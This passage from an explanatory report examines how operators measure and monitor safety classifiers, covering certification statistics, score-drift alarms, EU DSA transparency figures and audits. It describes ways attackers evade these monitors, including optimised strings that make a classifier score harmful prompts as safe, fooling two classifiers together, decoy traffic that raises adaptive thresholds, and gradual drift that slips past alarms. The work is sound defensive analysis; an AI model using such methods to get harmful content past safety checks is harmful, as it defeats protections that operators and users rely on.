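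An operator can distinguish changes in the classifier from changes in the traffic by running every new version on a sealed test set of labelled exchanges that the developers never see. If recall on the same items falls, the new version is worse. The set needs regular additions to cover new kinds of attack, and it loses its value if developers tune the next version to it.

Finally, the operator repeats the tests whenever the language model, the policy or the classifier changes. After a policy change, reviewers have to relabel the test set under the new rules. A new classifier can first run in shadow deployment. The retest should cover the whole system, since the surrounding software can change what text reaches the classifier. This happened accidentally in Leong's experiment, which included 300 long texts with a harmful passage at the beginning, middle or end. The software cut every text to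 its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text in 200 cases. Retesting won't catch changes that nobody tells the operator about, such as an update by an outside supplier, so the scheduled sampling has to continue.

### Certifying a classifier that may abstain

Some classifiers make a decision only when their confidence is high enough and leave other cases to a person. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how many labels it takes to certify such a classifier. A certificate guarantees, with a stated confidence, that at least 90 per cent of its decisions are correct. The paper calls the share of correct decisions "precision", although it can include decisions of every class.

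The certificate comes from an exact binomial test. A classifier that made *E* errors in *n* labelled decisions passes if

P(Bin(*n*, *α*) ≤ *E*) ≤ *γ*.

Here the highest acceptable error rate, *α*, is 10 per cent, and the accepted risk of certifying a classifier worse than that, *γ*, is 5 per cent. The left side is the chance that a classifier with an error rate of exactly *α* would make *E* errors or fewer. With 179 decisions, a classifier passes if it makes at most 11 errors. If its true error rate is 5 per cent, it makes about nine errors on average and passes 80 per cent of the time.

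Separate certificates for many languages or topics require many more labels. With fifty groups, the 5 per cent risk is split among them, so each group needs 450 labelled decisions for the same chance of passing, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9 per cent, just below the limit, each group needs 13,407. In a test on online comments, Priye and colleagues could certify a moderation classifier for 97 per cent of comments with one certificate, but only 85 per cent with five separate ones.

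A certificate applies only to traffic like the sample it came from. The team tested what happens when traffic changes, using classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. They raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the categories, to 30 per cent:

| Policy | Precision | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold and certificate | 0.753 | Not reported |
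| Reweighted with the exact new share | 0.935 | 45.5% |
| Reweighted with an estimated share | 0.867 | 68.7% |

Exact reweighting restored the guarantee, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting with an estimated share, which is all an operator would normally have, left precision below the 0.90 target.

Concept shift was harder to repair. The team simulated it by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged, so reweighting by input features could not correct for it. When 5 per cent of these answers changed, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, with 51.7 per cent of requests answered. At 10 per cent, the classifier no longer qualified for any certificate.

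Monitoring was also slow to detect a small concept shift. When 2.5 per cent of the confident correct answers became errors, a monitor that labelled 5 per cent of the traffic detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time. If these probes were requests, the monitor had about 100 labels. A rise in the error rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent is about one standard error in a sample of 100 but about five in a sample of 2,000, so labelling every probe would have made the change much easier to detect. The experiment was on request sorting, so the exact figures may not apply to content screening.

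### An alarm that watches the scores

An alarm based only on the classifier's scores needs no labels and can react sooner. Leong built one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of scores from harmless prompts. It measures the gap between the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and goes off when the gap exceeds a level that streams of harmless prompts rarely reach.

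The experiment covered 800 of the 3,600 planned configurations. It tested four safety classifiers on five kinds of changed prompt with two window lengths, and repeated each combination 20 times with random variation. Every stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The changes included paraphrases, mixed languages, published jailbreaks and attack strings.

In 694 of the 800 runs (86.8 per cent), the alarm sounded after the change but not in a matching stream without one. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to sound. In the other 106 runs, the alarm sounded too early or also sounded in the unchanged stream, but no run missed the change altogether.

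This was an easy test because the traffic switched from all harmless to mostly harmful in one step. Leong describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores, which doesn't show that the alarm can detect a loss of accuracy. In a simulation where only some of the traffic changed, 20 per cent of it had to change for the alarm to detect this at least 80 per cent of the time. Another method, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4 per cent to change, but took about 930 prompts. If one exchange in 10,000 is normally harmful, even 4 per cent would be a 400-fold increase.

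False alarms are a problem too. Depending on the classifier, 2.0 to 9.5 per cent of the unchanged 500-prompt streams set off the alarm, which would mean roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day for a service with a million daily exchanges. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless traffic, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Recalibrating on representative traffic should reduce this rate.

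The alarm can also miss an attack because the attack makes the classifier score harmful prompts as safe. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with added strings, which an algorithm had optimised until the classifier DeBERTa scored the prompts as safe. An alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed these prompts in 38 of 40 runs, since the scores looked like those of harmless traffic. Llama Guard, a classifier that the strings did not target, scored most of the same prompts as dangerous, and its alarm sounded in 14 of 40 runs.

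Comparing the scores of two classifiers works better in this case. Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa had let through. But an attacker who knows about the second classifier can try to fool both. In one experiment, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers got 11 of 20 prompts past both.

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt by reweighting old labelled examples to resemble the new traffic. This failed for three of the four classifiers because the program that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old example the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting. Compressing each prompt's internal representation to 32 numbers solved this for two classifiers on published jailbreaks, but Leong didn't test it on the other kinds of change.

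### Thresholds that adapt to an attacker

Leong's alarm keeps its reference scores and alarm level frozen. An operator might prefer a threshold that adjusts to the traffic, for example because reviewers can read only a fixed number of flagged exchanges a day. Attackers could then change the threshold through the traffic they send.

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and sets its threshold each night at the level that would have flagged the top 0.1 per cent of that day's scores. This normally flags 1,000 exchanges a day, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. An attacker then sends 900 harmless messages written to score very high, such as news reports about chemical weapons. These take up most of the top 0.1 per cent, so the next day's threshold is so high that only about 100 ordinary exchanges exceed it. If the 80 harmful exchanges were spread evenly among the original 1,000,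 the classifier now catches about eight.

A fixed flag rate can fail even without decoys. If harmful exchanges rise to 5,000 a day, the classifier still flags only about 1,000 exchanges, so its recall can't be higher than 20 per cent. An operator watching the flag rate would see no change.

A reference sample that updates itself has a similar weakness. An attacker who slowly increases the share of harmful prompts can keep each day's scores close to those of the day before. Gradual changes are hard to detect even with a frozen reference. When Leong raised the share of paraphrased harmful prompts to 15 per cent over 50 prompts, the alarm caught 33 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on how its level was calibrated.

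Labelling the traffic before updating the threshold doesn't fully solve the problem, because the decoys really are harmless and reviewers would correctly label them harmless. Limiting how many messages each account can contribute to the calibration sample makes the attack harder. The operator can also test each proposed threshold on the sealed test set to catch a large fall in recall before the threshold takes effect. A frozen threshold avoids the attack but becomes outdated as ordinary traffic changes, so a person should review it regularly.

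### What EU law makes platforms report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, including social media companies, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. According to the European Commission, this requirement has applied since 17 February 2024, and reports are due at least once a year. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break the figures down by official EU language. Small companies are exempt unless their platform is very large.

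The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the share of correct decisions is an unsuitable measure when violations are rare, and that a platform could choose both the data and the standard for what counts as correct. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now provides a common template in which platforms report each classifier's accuracy, precision and recall and describe how they calculated them. The template gives no formulas, and the figures are "for automatically removed content". Removed content alone is enough to calculate precision but not recall.

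The first reports on this template cover July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms. Together, the three measures show how common violations must have been in the data behind them. With accuracy *A*, precision *p*, recall *r* and prevalence *π*, missed violations make up (1 − *r*)*π* of all items and false positives make up *rπ*(1 − *p*)/*p*. These errors add up to 1 − *A*, so

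*π* = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*].

The last column applies this formula, a step that Trujillo and colleagues don't take:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
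| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

The platforms evidently measured different things. A program that never flagged anything would achieve YouTube's accuracy of 98.9 per cent at that prevalence. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of items, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89.5 per cent. This could happen if a platform averaged each measure over several classifiers, which would also make the other implied prevalences approximate.

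TikTok seems to define recall as the automated share of the violations it found, leaving out those that neither its software nor its staff noticed. Social Media Today reports that, in the same six months, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content without human review, and that 97.6 per cent of automated decisions were correct. These percentages match the recall and precision in the table. This definition would also explain an implied prevalence of 96 per cent.

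By that definition, recall can rise when a company employs fewer moderators, because people then find fewer violations and the automated share goes up. Shopifreaks (2026), a newsletter, reports that TikTok's moderation staff for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Automated systems made 94.1 per cent of TikTok's removals in those six months. The figures don't show that the staff cuts caused the small increase.

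The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Outsiders cannot yet easily compare error rates across platforms, although the European Commission says they can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions.

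### Who checks the figures

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most important responses to the problem that outsiders can't verify what platforms disclose. The auditors check compliance with the law, but the law sets no minimum precision or recall, so a company can comply with a classifier that misses half of all violations.

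The accounting firm KPMG (2026) finds that audit results have steadily improved but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. Davy notes that the first audit reports barely discussed how to measure whether moderation works. An auditor who only repeats the company's calculation would confirm TikTok's recall without learning how many violations went unnoticed. To find that out, the auditor would have to label a random sample of content that is still online.

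Outside researchers can check some of the figures platforms report against a public database, where platforms must record each moderation decision that affects a user. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these records with the platforms' own reports. X reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contained none. YouTube reported 30 million, compared with about 170,000 in the database. Such a comparison can show that at least one set of figures is wrong or incomplete. It can't measure precision, because the records don't identify the posts and outsiders therefore can't relabel them.

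The DSA also gives certain researchers access to platform data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to provide adequate access even to public data, such as the number of likes and comments.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers' reports on their safety classifiers have different strengths from platforms' reports. Anthropic's papers describe how the company trained its classifiers, how many attacks human testers tried, and how many refusals the classifiers caused on real traffic. The platforms' template includes nothing comparable on attacks. But Anthropic gives only a flag rate of 0.05 per cent for live traffic, and has not published precision or recall for that traffic. Facebook's report gives a recall of 52 per cent, though outsiders can't verify it.

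Developers also largely choose which figures to publish, and GovAI found no agreed way to judge their safeguards. The EU has begun to create a route for outside checks. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes rules, in force since 10 August 2026, for how the Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models. They cover how the Commission gets technical access to a model and appoints independent experts. The rules concern the models, and it is not yet clear how closely the experts will examine the classifiers around them.

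### The case for and against outside access

The main argument for outside access is that an operator has reasons to publish flattering figures. It chooses the sample, the definition of a violation and the test date, and any of these can change the result. Davy reports that experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company in 2019 to publish precision and recall. More than six years later, the company hadn't done so voluntarily, although it used such measures internally. Both figures appeared in its first report on the EU template.

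Privacy is a serious objection to audits, especially for AI services. Conversations can contain medical details, legal problems or a company's secrets, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote them. To measure recall, an auditor must also read some conversations the classifier didn't flag. One compromise is to let auditors label a random sample on the operator's own computers and take away only totals. They would have to draw the sample themselves, or at least verify how the operator drew it.

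Access can also help people evade the classifier. Leong's most successful attacks used the internal calculations of both classifiers, so giving many people access to those calculations would be far riskier than releasing error rates. Detailed error rates carry some risk too, because an attacker could use a table of recall by language to choose which language to try. But users of that language could use the same table to see how well the service protects them. An auditor could give the full table to the operator and the regulator, and publish the lowest recall without naming the language until the operator has fixed the weakness.
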